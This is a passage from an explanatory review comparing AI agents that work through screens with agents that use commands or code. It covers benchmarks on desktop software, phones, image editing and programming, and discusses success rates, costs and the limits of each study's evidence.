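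These counts are rough because each run got only one label, and causes can overlap. An agent may fail to find a menu, for example, because it doesn't know the procedure. The repair experiment also suggests that the figure for the skill layer overstates how many failures it alone caused. GPT-5.5 failed 228 tasks with the original commands. If the skill layer had been the only obstacle in 94% of them, completing it should have raised the score to about 97%, but the score reached only 69.3%. Many of those runs would presumably have hit a second obstacle after the first. An agent can also fail because it doesn't find a working command or calls it at the wrong moment.

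Zhou and colleagues also tried to help the agent that worked through the screen. For 176 tasks, they gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions that named the menus and dialogs to use. Its pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task, and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. So the directions saved the agent some searching, but few of its failures came from not knowing the steps. It still had to click the right things and keep track of where it was.

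### OpenComputer: commands with fewer restrictions

The ban on scripts made the comparison cleaner, but few people would impose it on an agent they wanted to use. *OpenComputer* let the command agent combine the CLI-Anything commands with Bash (the standard Linux command line) and its own Python scripts. On the 343 shared tasks, from 14 applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% on screen and 67.2% through commands. That gap is about 6 points, compared with 24 for the same model in the 440-task study.

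The freedom to write scripts is the obvious explanation, though the two studies also differ in their tasks and wording. If anything, the wording should have widened the gap, because the original instructions were written for screen use. The 6-point difference on 343 tasks also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way if the two scores are treated as independent samples, so the true difference could be zero. Results for each task would allow a more precise estimate.

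The difference in time is much clearer. Sonnet took 622 seconds per task on screen and 141 through commands. Per passed task, that is about 14 minutes on screen and three and a half through commands, so commands were still faster here after accounting for failures. GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% of tasks on screen in less than half of Sonnet's time, partly because it often put several clicks and keystrokes into a single step. Times are best compared within one study, because Sonnet's screen runs took two and a half times as long here as in the 440-task study.

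*OpenComputer* also shows why this comparison needs a verifier that reads files. On 120 completed runs, its programmed checks agreed with human judges 113 times. A language model judging from the run's record and screenshots agreed 95 times, and it had particular trouble with terminal work, where much of the evidence had scrolled out of view. Grading from screenshots would have put command agents at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their work.

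### Phones

The result seems to be the opposite on phones. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, command agents control an Android phone by typing instructions into a developer tool, without receiving images of the screen. The best of them, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, passed 68.9% of the study's own 45 tasks, while the best screen agent passed 33.3%.

But the researchers had chosen those tasks to favour commands and confirmed that commands could solve all 45. One task is to list the apps that have permission to track the phone's location. The widest relative gap was on tasks that combine several apps, such as checking whether anyone had sent a text during yesterday's meetings. The best command agent passed 48% of these, and no screen agent passed more than 11%.

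On ordinary phone tasks the results were much closer. The study used two existing benchmarks, AndroidWorld, with 116 tasks, and MobileWorld, with 117 longer tasks that often involve several apps. Claude Code passed 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of the MobileWorld tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best screen agent the researchers ran themselves, passed 69.3% and 43.2%. Developers of other screen agents had reported up to 77.6% and 52.1%. Weaker command agents did badly on MobileWorld, where one based on MiniMax M2.7 passed only 16.8%.

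None of these pairs used the same model on both sides. The screen agents that the researchers ran used small models with downloadable weights, while the best command agent used one of the strongest commercial models of its time. A later paper, *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough correction. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, the next version of the command agent's model, on both benchmarks without giving it code to work with, and the model scored 69.0% and 51.3%. The two studies used different harnesses, and *StateAct* gave partial credit, so this isn't a matched comparison either. But it suggests that equally strong models may show hardly any gap on ordinary phone tasks.

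Some phone tasks can't be done with commands. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, people and language models worked together to find command solutions for 103 of the AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the MobileWorld tasks. The tasks they couldn't solve this way included copying figures from a photographed receipt, drawing freehand and recording sound.

The form of the commands also mattered, at least for one model. GPT-5.3 Codex passed 48.9% of AndroidWorld tasks with the raw command line and 63.2% when it was also given four simple tools for reading, writing and finding files and querying databases. It improved partly because the tools handled quotation marks and other special characters, which the model often got wrong. The tools changed the other models' scores by at most 1.4 points. The same commands can evidently hinder one model much more than another, as with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the desktop.

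### Is the gap closing?

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, argue that screen agents lagged far behind agents with APIs two years ago, but that the strongest now do about equally well either way. Their own test, published in November, was part of an effort to show that an agent trained to use ordinary software could also steer through physical spaces. They built programs that display a 3D scene or a video and provide buttons for acting on it, then entered four competitions with them. On part of the practice data for each competition, they compared the buttons with an API, keeping the model, the inputs and the available operations the same.

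| Competition task | API | Screen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a place described in words | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Find a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Mark the part of an object to use, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The scores use a different measure for each competition, all on a scale from 0 to 100. No gap between screen and commands is larger than four points, and the screen scored higher in two of the four.

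This is good evidence that a screen needn't be a handicap in itself. But Aggarwal and Welleck built both interfaces and gave them the same operations, so turning left takes one key press or one API call. In ordinary applications, people designed the screens over many years for human users, and settings can be several menus deep. The commands, if there are any, may not cover everything the screen offers. The 440-task study measured the effect of that mismatch, and these four tasks leave it out.

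They also can't show a trend. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted to compare successive generations of Google's Gemini Flash models, but their table has only one pair of scores for each competition. For evidence of change over time, they rely on their earlier work on programming, in which the gap narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next, and on ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition. AI Engineer's *AI agents and specialized intelligence research* describes NeoCognition as a company developing agents that learn to specialise in their working environments. Aggarwal and Welleck say the strongest agents on ApprenticeBench succeed at least as often through GUIs as through APIs, but they give no figures, so it's hard to tell how large the difference is or what was available to the API agents.

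In the 2026 comparisons that tested the same model both ways on desktop software, models scored higher through the screen than through commands, by up to 35 points in the 440-task study, by 25 and 28 on OSWorld-Verified before the audit, and by 6 on *OpenComputer*. "Closing" may therefore be the wrong word for the gap, since it assumes that the screen is behind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 24 points in one study and 6 in another published within weeks of it. If the choice of tasks and permitted commands can move one model's gap by 18 points, then comparing an old study with a new one won't reveal a trend. Finding one would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks with the same tools. Screen agents have clearly caught up a great deal since the first OSWorld tests in 2024, but whether they are now level with commands depends on which commands a study permits.

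### Agents that use both

Outside experiments, an agent can use both screens and commands, and *CoAct-1* (2025) was an early attempt to combine them. Its "orchestrator" breaks the request into subtasks and gives each one to either a "programmer", which writes, runs and revises code over several rounds, or a "GUI operator", which looks at the screen and clicks. On the factory dashboard, the programmer could change the threshold in the settings file, and the GUI operator could then confirm that the reading of 86 was no longer marked red.

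Yang and colleagues, at Salesforce, took this further in July 2026. In their system, StateAct, the main agent works only in code and has no mouse. It hands a subtask to a screen agent only when it can find no file or database to edit, or when the result exists only as something visible. They tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, which gives a comparison of three ways of working with one model:

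| How Claude Opus 4.8 worked | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Shell commands only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct (code, with a screen agent to call on) | 26.9% | 61.6% |

Combining the screen and commands worked better than using either alone. The combination cost about $7.80 per task, compared with roughly $72 for the screen agent, partly because each screenshot takes up a lot of the model's input and a long task on screen needs hundreds of them.

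Mixing pathways accounts for only part of StateAct's result. StateAct also keeps a written plan and has an independent checker that inspects the saved files before the agent may finish. Without the checker, full completion fell to 23.1%, and without the plan and the summaries of earlier steps it fell to 21.3%, barely above the screen agent. The shell-only agent had none of this help, so its low score partly reflects a plainer harness. The test also had only 108 tasks, so the 5-point gap between the screen and shell agents is about five tasks.

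In StateAct, the main agent called on the screen agent in 28 of the 108 tasks, and for only 1.1% of its own steps. But when Yang and colleagues replaced the screen agent with a much weaker screen model of their own, full completion dropped from 26.9% to 18.5%. The same swap made almost no difference on shorter desktop tasks or on phones. It seems that a long task often includes one or two steps that can only be done through the screen, and failing one of them is enough to lose full credit.

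Giving the main agent the mouse directly, instead of the helper, cut full completion to 18.5%, less than working on screen alone, so an extra pathway doesn't automatically help. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct scored 78.4% and the screen agent 77.3%, so most of the benefit of mixing pathways was on long tasks. Of the 79 tasks that StateAct didn't fully complete, Yang and colleagues traced 38 to wrong values or misread instructions, which have little to do with pathways.

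In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) let the model choose its method. Their agent can use code, screenshots with a mouse, or an intermediate method in which it reads the accessibility tree and operates a control by its reference. It can tick a checkbox this way without locating it in an image. One call can contain several such actions, and the harness returns a list of what changed, so the agent doesn't have to look at the screen after every click.

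Switching between methods is risky because an action through one can make what the agent learned through another out of date. For example, if the agent takes a screenshot and then presses a button through the accessibility tree that opens a dialog, a click at a position from the old screenshot will land on the dialog. Before each click, Wang and colleagues' harness therefore compares the current window layout with the one in the last screenshot and blocks the click if they differ.

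On OSWorld 2.0, this agent fully completed 35.2% of the tasks with Claude Opus 5, against 31.4% for the screen agent on the official leaderboard at the time, and it cost 20% less. But Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists the same model at 44.33%, so comparisons between different people's runs are unreliable. Wang and colleagues also made a matched comparison, using GPT-6 Astra, with CUA Driver, an older tool that offers all three methods. Their agent had a higher partial score, 72.4% against 68.8%, but fully completed only one more task, 32.4% against 31.5%.

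Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld tasks with some methods removed. The agent scored 65.6% with everything available, 62.8% without the accessibility tools, and 66.1% without screenshots and the mouse, although this last version needed 12% more steps than the full one. An agent that can read the names and states of controls as text may therefore hardly need to see the screen on tasks of this kind. However, none of these versions used only the screen. *OpenComputer* lists a published score of 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues stopped runs after 100 steps or 30 minutes. Together, these results don't establish that mixing methods beats using the screen alone on short tasks.

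Models also chose very differently when given the same methods. GPT-5.4 made 80% of its desktop calls through the accessibility tree and Grok 4.7 made 68%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash split its calls about evenly. Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94% of its calls. In about 30% of the tasks where the other three models used the screen, they only looked at it and did everything else through text.

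## Images: painting pixels, writing drawing code, operating an editor

Suppose someone wants to change the red roof in a picture of a house to blue. An image model generates a whole new picture. It copies most of the old one but produces every pixel again, so the windows may shift slightly, the sky may change shade, and the small print on a sign may come out misspelled. If the house is an SVG file, a program can change only the roof's fill colour, and the browser draws the windows from the same numbers as before. Similarly, the fill command in an image editor such as GIMP changes only the pixels inside the selected area.

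Editing commands can still go wrong. An agent may select part of the wall along with the roof, or the roof and the door may share one colour setting, so that changing it turns both blue. Commands also need separate objects to act on, so a model that has only a flat picture of the house must redraw the whole house in code before it can change the roof, and it may get the windows wrong.

With an image model, the damage can build up over several edits. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Banana* that each step regenerates the previous step's picture, so fine detail degrades even in places nobody asked to change.

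### How exact are painted edits?

Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench Deterministic Evaluation of Precise Visual Editing*, tested 11 image models on 20 operations that have exactly one correct result, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right or removing the second-largest shape. A program generates the starting picture, instruction and correct answer for each of the 1,920 test problems, so scoring needs no human or model judge. The models had to paint their answers without using code or tools.

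The score for one problem is

score = C / (E + W),

where E is the number of pixels that should change, C is the number of those that match the answer, and W is the number of pixels that should have stayed the same but didn't. A pixel matches if its colour is close enough to the correct one. PaintBench calculates the score at eleven tolerances, from an exact match to a difference that is visible at a glance, and averages them.

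This measure is strict. Suppose a model has to recolour a triangle of 10,000 pixels on a 1024 by 1024 canvas. It gets 9,000 of them right but also alters 10,000 background pixels, about 1% of the canvas. Its score is 9,000 / 20,000, or 45%.

Even so, the scores were low. Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highest, and no model with downloadable weights averaged more than 6.7%.

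| Type of edit | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, rotating, reflecting, scaling or shearing a shape | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adding, removing, copying, bordering or cropping | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Changing colours | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Edits that require counting, comparing or reading a key | 22.6% | 15.9% |
| All 20 operations | 17.1% | 16.3% |

The easiest operation was removing a shape, on which GPT-Image-2 scored 50.6%. No model exceeded 7.8% on scaling or shearing. The two leading models had very different weaknesses. When asked to recolour and remove shapes according to a key in the picture, Nano Banana 2 scored 47.1% and GPT-Image-2 only 19.4%. A striped background cut both models' scores by 40 to 50% compared with the same kinds of task on a plain background.

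PaintBench also shows how much of a picture changes when it shouldn't. On plain scenes in standard colours, Nano Banana 2 exactly reproduced only 13.6% of the pixels that should have stayed the same, and with less common colours only 0.9%. Some of these differences would be too small to see, so Xu and colleagues also counted only the clearly visible ones. A typical model changed one to eight times as many pixels as it should have when the edit covered a large area, and 50 to 1,400 times as many when it covered less than 32 by 32 pixels.

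Results were similar on Xu and colleagues' companion test of 600 chart edits, where the two leading models averaged just under 16%. Both scored about 65% at sorting the bars of a bar chart, but less than 1% at removing an outlying point from a scatter plot. A single dot covers so few pixels that small changes elsewhere in the picture outweigh it in the score. A trend line drawn a few pixels too high would also score close to zero, though many readers would accept it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too harsh on small or thin targets. The scores show that image models aren't exact, which matters more to an engineer than to someone illustrating a blog post.

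Programs drew all of PaintBench's answer pictures, so the right commands can score 100%. PaintBench doesn't test how often an agent would find those commands.

### VAO-Bench: the same edits in pixels and in code

In *Pixels or Code?*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave image models, code-writing models and agents the same edits to make. Their benchmark, VAO-Bench, has 1,573 tasks on charts, diagrams, web pages and documents. Each system received a picture and a short instruction, like the request to raise the factory dashboard's threshold. Image models returned a new picture. The code-writing models and agents were told which drawing language to use and returned code, which the researchers rendered.

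The pictures came from code that the systems didn't receive. Guo and colleagues made the correct answers by having language models edit that code and then rendering it again. This process generated 6,294 candidate tasks, and five human reviewers kept about a quarter of them.

Each task has a checklist with up to three kinds of item: the change the user requested, its consequences elsewhere in the picture, and the content that should stay the same. A model judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, compares the output with the correct answer and marks each item as satisfied or not. It also rates visual quality from 1 to 5. The scores below are the shares of items satisfied. Each system had 30 minutes per task, and a task with no usable output scored zero.

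| System | Requested change | Consequences | Preservation | Visual quality | Finished in time | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image models** | | | | | | |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.916 | 4.47 | 100% | 154 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.756 | 0.622 | 0.890 | 4.20 | 94.0% | 227 |
| **Code in one go** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.806 | 0.664 | 0.925 | 4.06 | 97.2% | 300 |
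| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.778 | 0.631 | 0.826 | 3.99 | 94.7% | 354 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.458 | 2.24 | 50.4% | 1,353 |
| **Agents** | | | | | | |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.825 | 0.698 | 0.957 | 4.43 | 96.9% | 810 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-Flash | 0.759 | 0.630 | 0.901 | 4.27 | 82.6% | 1,080 |
| Codex, GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.770 | 0.634 | 0.855 | 3.76 | 65.6% | 1,308 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-Flash | 0.766 | 0.635 | 0.912 | 4.30 | 80.4% | 1,100 |
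| Claude Code, GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.203 | 1.03 | 4.58% | 1,782 |

GPT-Image-2 was the fastest system and made the best-looking pictures, but it got only about half of the consequences right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.664 by writing code in one go. Inside Codex, where it could render its code, look at the result and revise, it scored 0.698 but took 810 seconds per task instead of 300.

Only the two GPT-5.6 Sol results come from the same model, so GPT-Image-2's lower score could come from weaker reasoning just as easily as from a disadvantage of painting. The two GPT-5.6 Sol results aren't fully comparable either, because the model ran at a very high reasoning setting when it wrote code in one go and at a medium setting in Codex. The lower setting probably reduced the agent's score.

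Part of the agent's advantage comes from how Guo and colleagues scored runs that ran out of time. If an agent had already saved a usable drawing, they counted it, and 31 Codex runs counted only because of this rule. A model writing its code in one go had no drawing to count until it finished. Among the tasks with usable output, the agent's lead on consequences shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.0.

Working as an agent did not improve DeepSeek-Flash's score on consequences, which stayed between 0.630 and 0.635 in all three setups. Its score for preserving the rest of the picture rose from 0.826 to 0.901 in Codex and 0.912 in Claude Code. Being able to look at the result therefore seems to help a model copy the picture more faithfully, but not to help it much in working out what else should change.

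Looking at the rendered drawing also helps a model with layout. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code for diagrams of computer systems without seeing the result, its usable drawings had an average visual quality score of 2.78. In Codex, where it could see the result, the average was 3.84.

Claude Code running GLM-5.3-Flash finished only 72 of the 1,573 tasks in time. It made about 29 tool calls per task but spent most of its time analysing the picture, and it started writing a drawing in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. The same model finished 65.6% of the tasks in Codex. The Claude Code agent's score of 0.088 on consequences therefore comes almost entirely from running out of time and doesn't measure how well the model can draw.

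### Where code helps

On average, code seems better than painting for consequences, but this depends on the kind of picture and the image model. The table gives the share of consequences each system got right.

| Kind of picture | GPT-Image-2 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, code in one go | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business web pages | 0.371 | 0.590 | 0.448 | 0.465 |
| Dashboards | 0.381 | 0.570 | 0.492 | 0.517 |
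| Scientific documents | 0.515 | 0.671 | 0.662 | 0.688 |
| Flowcharts | 0.632 | 0.443 | 0.724 | 0.774 |
| System diagrams | 0.628 | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.734 |
| Circuits | 0.659 | 0.731 | 0.659 | 0.771 |
| Statistical charts | 0.502 | 0.648 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Mathematical figures | 0.390 | 0.641 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Chemical diagrams | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.755 |

Code has by far its largest lead on mathematical figures, probably because plotting code calculates a curve from its equation, so changing the equation moves the curve automatically. On a web page, a total is often just typed text. Unless the model also writes code to calculate the total, it has to notice that the total is out of date and work out the new one itself.

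Seedream, an image model from ByteDance, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on web pages and dashboards, even when GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent. Seedream scored low on flowcharts mostly because it ran out of time, and nearly all of its 95 unfinished tasks were flowcharts. On the tasks it finished, it got 66.1% of all consequences right, compared with 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol writing code in one go. The gap between the two image models is larger than the gap between the better one and writing code.

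Code's advantage was larger on harder edits. On easy tasks, such as renaming a label, GPT-Image-2 made 89.7% of the requested changes and GPT-5.6 Sol's code made 91.6%. On hard tasks, which involve changing a rule or restructuring a diagram, the figures were 62.2% and 72.8%.

Qwen3.5 judged all these scores and also helped to build the benchmark. It wrote the code for the original pictures, edited that code to produce the correct answers and reviewed the results. Human reviewers screened the tasks, but Guo and colleagues report no check of the judge's scores against human ones. The judge was instructed to ignore harmless differences in fonts and layout, but it might still give higher scores to output that resembles the correct answer. Since that answer came from code, such a bias would favour the code-writing systems. A gap of two or three points is too small to rely on without a human check.

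The judge's preservation score is also a much looser measure than PaintBench's. GPT-Image-2 scored 0.916 because nearly all the labels, values and connections on the checklist were still there. The judge doesn't check whether every background pixel kept its colour, and most people editing a flowchart wouldn't care.

### Spelling out the consequences

To find out why systems missed so many consequences, Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 316 of the tasks to list every change. One original instruction was to lower the minimum order on a sales dashboard from $50 to $40. The longer version added that orders of $43 and $45 were no longer at risk, the revenue at risk fell from $126.50 to $38.50, and the number of orders at risk fell from three to one.

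With the longer instructions, GPT-Image-2's score on consequences rose from 0.551 to 0.868, eliminating about 70% of its misses, while its visual quality stayed the same. So the model could usually paint the right numbers and colours when the instructions supplied them, and most of its errors had come from working them out.

DeepSeek-Flash showed the same pattern when writing code, rising from 0.652 to 0.886 once the consequences were spelled out. GPT-Image-2 was then less than two points behind it. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but the small gap makes it hard to argue that painting itself explains most of GPT-Image-2's deficit.

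The longer instructions named many of the things the judge checked, because they came from the records that Guo and colleagues used to make the correct answers. A real user who could list every consequence would already have done much of the work. A more realistic test would have GPT-5.6 Sol work out the consequences and then either write the code itself or pass its list to GPT-Image-2. That would keep the reasoning the same and change only how the picture is made.

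In a further test, DeepSeek-Flash received the original code behind each picture. Its score on consequences rose only from 0.652 to 0.696, but its preservation score rose from 0.842 to 0.959 and its average time fell from 366 seconds to 87. Without the original code, DeepSeek-Flash had to rebuild the whole picture from what it could see, and it preserved less than GPT-Image-2 did by repainting. The protection that editing commands offer therefore depends on having the original file, which people usually have when editing their own charts but lack when working from a screenshot.

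### Working in an editing program

An agent can also edit an image the way a designer would, by opening it in an editing program and using the tools on the screen. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on this kind of on-screen work with 538 tasks in 11 applications, including image and vector design, video editing, audio production and 3D work. Verifiers graded the results.

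Of the 538 tasks, 386 had fixed instructions. Kimi K2.6 completed 33.8% of these and GPT-5.4 completed 31.6%, the best results among 18 agents. The averages hide a steep drop on long jobs:

| Type of task | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One simple operation | 41.7% | 39.0% |
| Two to four linked operations | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| A long job with several related parts | 21.6% | 9.5% |

Extra steps helped Kimi K2.6 only a little. With a limit of 300 steps, it completed 13 more tasks after step 100 and none after step 200. On a smaller set of tasks, it succeeded 28.7% of the time on a single run but completed 45.6% of the tasks at least once in six runs, so many of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes do.

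GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of the other 152 tasks, in which a simulated user changed the requirements, interrupted, or left out something important. The agents did worst when they needed to ask a question, because they usually guessed instead. An image model also guesses when a request is vague, but it produces its guess in a couple of minutes and the user can try again.

These scores are averages over all the applications, so they don't show how well the agents edit images. The visual-design tasks in the 440-task study don't show this either, because many of them checked only the structure of a diagram. Both GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 have successors, which would probably do better.

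*DeskCraft* didn't test an image model, and neither PaintBench nor VAO-Bench tested an agent working in an editor such as GIMP or Photoshop. So none of the three shows whether it's better to repaint a picture or to edit it in a program. Comparing scores across them would be misleading, because *DeskCraft* gives no credit for a partly finished task, while VAO-Bench gives credit for each satisfied item.

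PaintBench's tasks would suit a direct comparison well, because each has one correct picture and the scoring doesn't depend on how a system produced its answer. An agent in GIMP could move a shape by exactly 50 pixels once it had selected the shape cleanly. I expect its mistakes would come mostly from selecting the wrong area or failing to find a menu, and that it would preserve the rest of the picture better than repainting does.

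### Combining code with image models

*GenClaw* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines code's ability to place objects exactly with an image model's ability to render texture and light. Claude Opus 4.6 first works out what the picture should contain, searching the web if necessary. It then writes code for a rough sketch with every object in place, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image turns the sketch into a finished picture. If the user wants four cups to the left of three apples, the code draws exactly seven objects in the right positions, and the image model has to paint over them without adding or losing any.

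On GenEval++, which tests image generation from complicated descriptions, GenClaw scored 0.878, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Image alone scored 0.775. GenClaw's lead was largest where the description specified both the positions and numbers of objects (0.925 against 0.675), and small where it specified only colours (0.875 against 0.850). That is the pattern to expect if the sketch caused the improvement. But GenClaw also adds a strong language model, web search and a review of the finished picture, and the study didn't remove these one at a time to measure their effects. Mind-Brush, an agent that searches and reasons but has no code sketch, scored 0.782.

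The benefit was smaller for text. GenClaw, which uses code to set the words on a poster, scored 0.989 in English and 0.988 in Chinese on a test of long passages. Seedream 4.5, an ordinary image model, scored 0.989 and 0.987. Writing code now gives almost no advantage on this test, though it may once have been the only reliable way to get a paragraph spelled correctly.

For edits, GenClaw separates the picture into layers, fills in the parts that were hidden behind other objects, changes the layer it needs to change and stacks the layers again. On the ImgEdit benchmark, this greatly reduced unwanted changes:

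| System | Score for carrying out the edit | Similarity of the unedited area (PSNR, in decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 4.69 | 16.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 4.51 | 20.19 |
| GenClaw | 4.29 | 27.87 |

PSNR measures how closely the pixels match the original, and higher is better. GenClaw scored 7.7 decibels higher than Gemini, so its average squared error was roughly six times smaller. But GenClaw was slightly worse at making the requested edit, and GPT-Image-1.5, which was best at making it, changed the rest of the picture the most. A user would probably prefer GenClaw for changing one word on a finished poster, but not for creating a dramatic new look.

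GenClaw is slower than an image model alone, and mistakes in the code, such as an object at the wrong size, can carry over into the finished picture. It also needs a powerful image model, because open models often left the sketch looking flat or added obvious flaws. Ye, He and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as image models improve.

Agent Banana protects the rest of the picture without any drawing code. A planner breaks the user's request into single edits. An executor then finds the object to change, cuts out the area around it at full resolution, has an image model edit only that piece, and blends the result back into the original. The image model never receives the pixels outside the cut-out area, so it can't alter them. The system can also check its work, try again or return to an earlier version.

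*Agent Banana* tests its system on 96 editing sessions with images of about 12 million pixels, roughly eleven times as many as in PaintBench's standard pictures. Each session had three instructions that built on one another. The system had the best scores in the test for keeping the other objects unchanged (0.871 out of 1) and for preserving the background. The paper describes its performance on following the instructions only as competitive.

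Editing an image one piece at a time makes it harder to handle changes that an edit requires elsewhere. If an image model receives only the corner of a dashboard that shows the threshold, it can't correct an alert count in the opposite corner. The planner has to infer that the count must change and order a separate edit for it. The systems tested in VAO-Bench lost most of their points on this kind of inference.

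## Code: writing a program and changing one through an editor

An AI model can code in three ways. It can write a program as its answer (native output), for example when someone asks for a function that sorts a list of names. It can change existing files by sending edit commands to its harness. Or it can open the files in a code editor and work there with a mouse and keyboard, as a human programmer does. The model composes the new code itself in all three cases, but they differ in how the code gets to the right place in the right file and in whether the model can run it and fix what goes wrong.

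*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compares one-shot fixes with fixes made through commands on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from open-source Python projects. A fix counts only if the project's tests pass. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of the tasks in one shot, working from the files that a search program ranked as most relevant. It solved 11.0% as an agent with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.0% with commands designed for language models. The one-shot attempts lacked feedback, and they also couldn't repair a file that the search program had failed to find. They cost about 13 cents a task, compared with $1.67 for the agent with the specially designed commands.

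### Programming with Pixels

In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) tested agents that used VS Code with a mouse and keyboard. VS Code has a file browser, a terminal and a debugger as well as a text editor. They collected about 5,400 tasks of 15 types, from completing a short function to rebuilding a web page from a picture and changing the editor's settings. They ran 20 tasks of each type, 300 in total, and gave agents 20 steps per task. A verifier then graded the final state, often by running tests on the code.

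Each model worked in two setups. In the screen-only setup, it received a screenshot at every step and could only click and type. In the other, it could also edit files and run shell commands directly. The experiment therefore measures how much direct access helps a model that can already use the screen, and doesn't compare using the screen with using commands alone.

In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest both ways, with 10.2% using only the screen and 46.8% using file and shell commands. GPT-4o scored 5.3% and 32.3%.

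Many of the screen agents' problems came from simply getting text into a file. They mistook which panel was active and typed code into the search bar. They put lines in the wrong place or got the indentation wrong, which in Python can change what a program does or stop it from running. They also overlooked the wavy underlines VS Code uses to mark errors.

The agents rarely recovered from such mistakes and often repeated an action that had failed. Aggarwal and Welleck tested this by secretly blocking one of a model's actions. The next screenshot showed that nothing had changed, but the model carried on as though the action had worked.

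To estimate how much the agents would gain from using the editor properly, Aggarwal and Welleck wrote commands for some of its features. One command opened a live preview of a web page, so an agent could compare its work with the original without finding the right menu. Each command carried out a fixed series of steps that the agent could in principle have performed itself. With these commands, the average score on Design2Code, a test of rebuilding web pages, rose from 48.1% to 79.5%.

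That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the ready-made commands. The 79.5% averages three models, while the 48.1% matches the average of all five models in the study, including the weaker GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash. The three models had averaged 59.7% without the extra help, so the gain was about 20 points, not 31. On SWE-bench bugs, the assisted agents scored 19%, while the same three models had averaged 20% without help. Design2Code scores combine several measures of similarity rather than counting passes, and an agent that never received the picture still scored 40.4% in a later test.

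Claude sometimes needed only a hint to complete a task. Four tasks involved renaming something throughout a project, which is risky with plain search-and-replace because the same name can refer to different things in different places. VS Code has a rename feature, opened with F2, that distinguishes between them. Claude completed none of the four tasks without a hint and two when the prompt mentioned the feature. Four tasks are too few to measure how much the hint helped, but Claude evidently failed at first to use a feature it was able to use.

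Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) updated *Programming with Pixels* for the ICLR machine-learning conference, with some changed tasks and two newer Claude models:

| Model | Screen only | With file and shell commands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | 50.7% | 27.8 points |

The screen-only score more than doubled in seven months, while the score with commands rose by five points. This version also includes mini-swe-agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4 entirely through shell commands and scored 48.8%. On these tasks, the same model did about twice as well through commands as on the screen, the reverse of the 2026 results on ordinary desktop software.

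The size of the difference depended heavily on the task. These are Claude Sonnet 4's averages over repeated runs:

| Type of task | Screen only | With file and shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a short function | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| Fixing a SWE-bench bug | 5.0% | 28.3% |
| Writing a database query | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Rebuilding a web page from a picture | 60.9% | 87.1% |
| Writing code to redraw a chart | 68.3% | 77.4% |
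| Changing VS Code's settings | 56.7% | 48.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 knew how to write the short functions, since it got all of them right when it could save them with a command. When it had to work through the screen, it usually failed to get the same kind of code into the file. In the table, the screen-only agent did better only on settings tasks, and with 20 tasks the difference could easily be chance. The other agent had file commands but used the screen for settings tasks too.

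When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed 250 steps on three sets of bug-fixing tasks, the screen-only agent still averaged only 18.3%, compared with 43.3% for the agent with commands. The 20-step limit therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could have contributed, because opening a file and finding a line takes several steps on screen.

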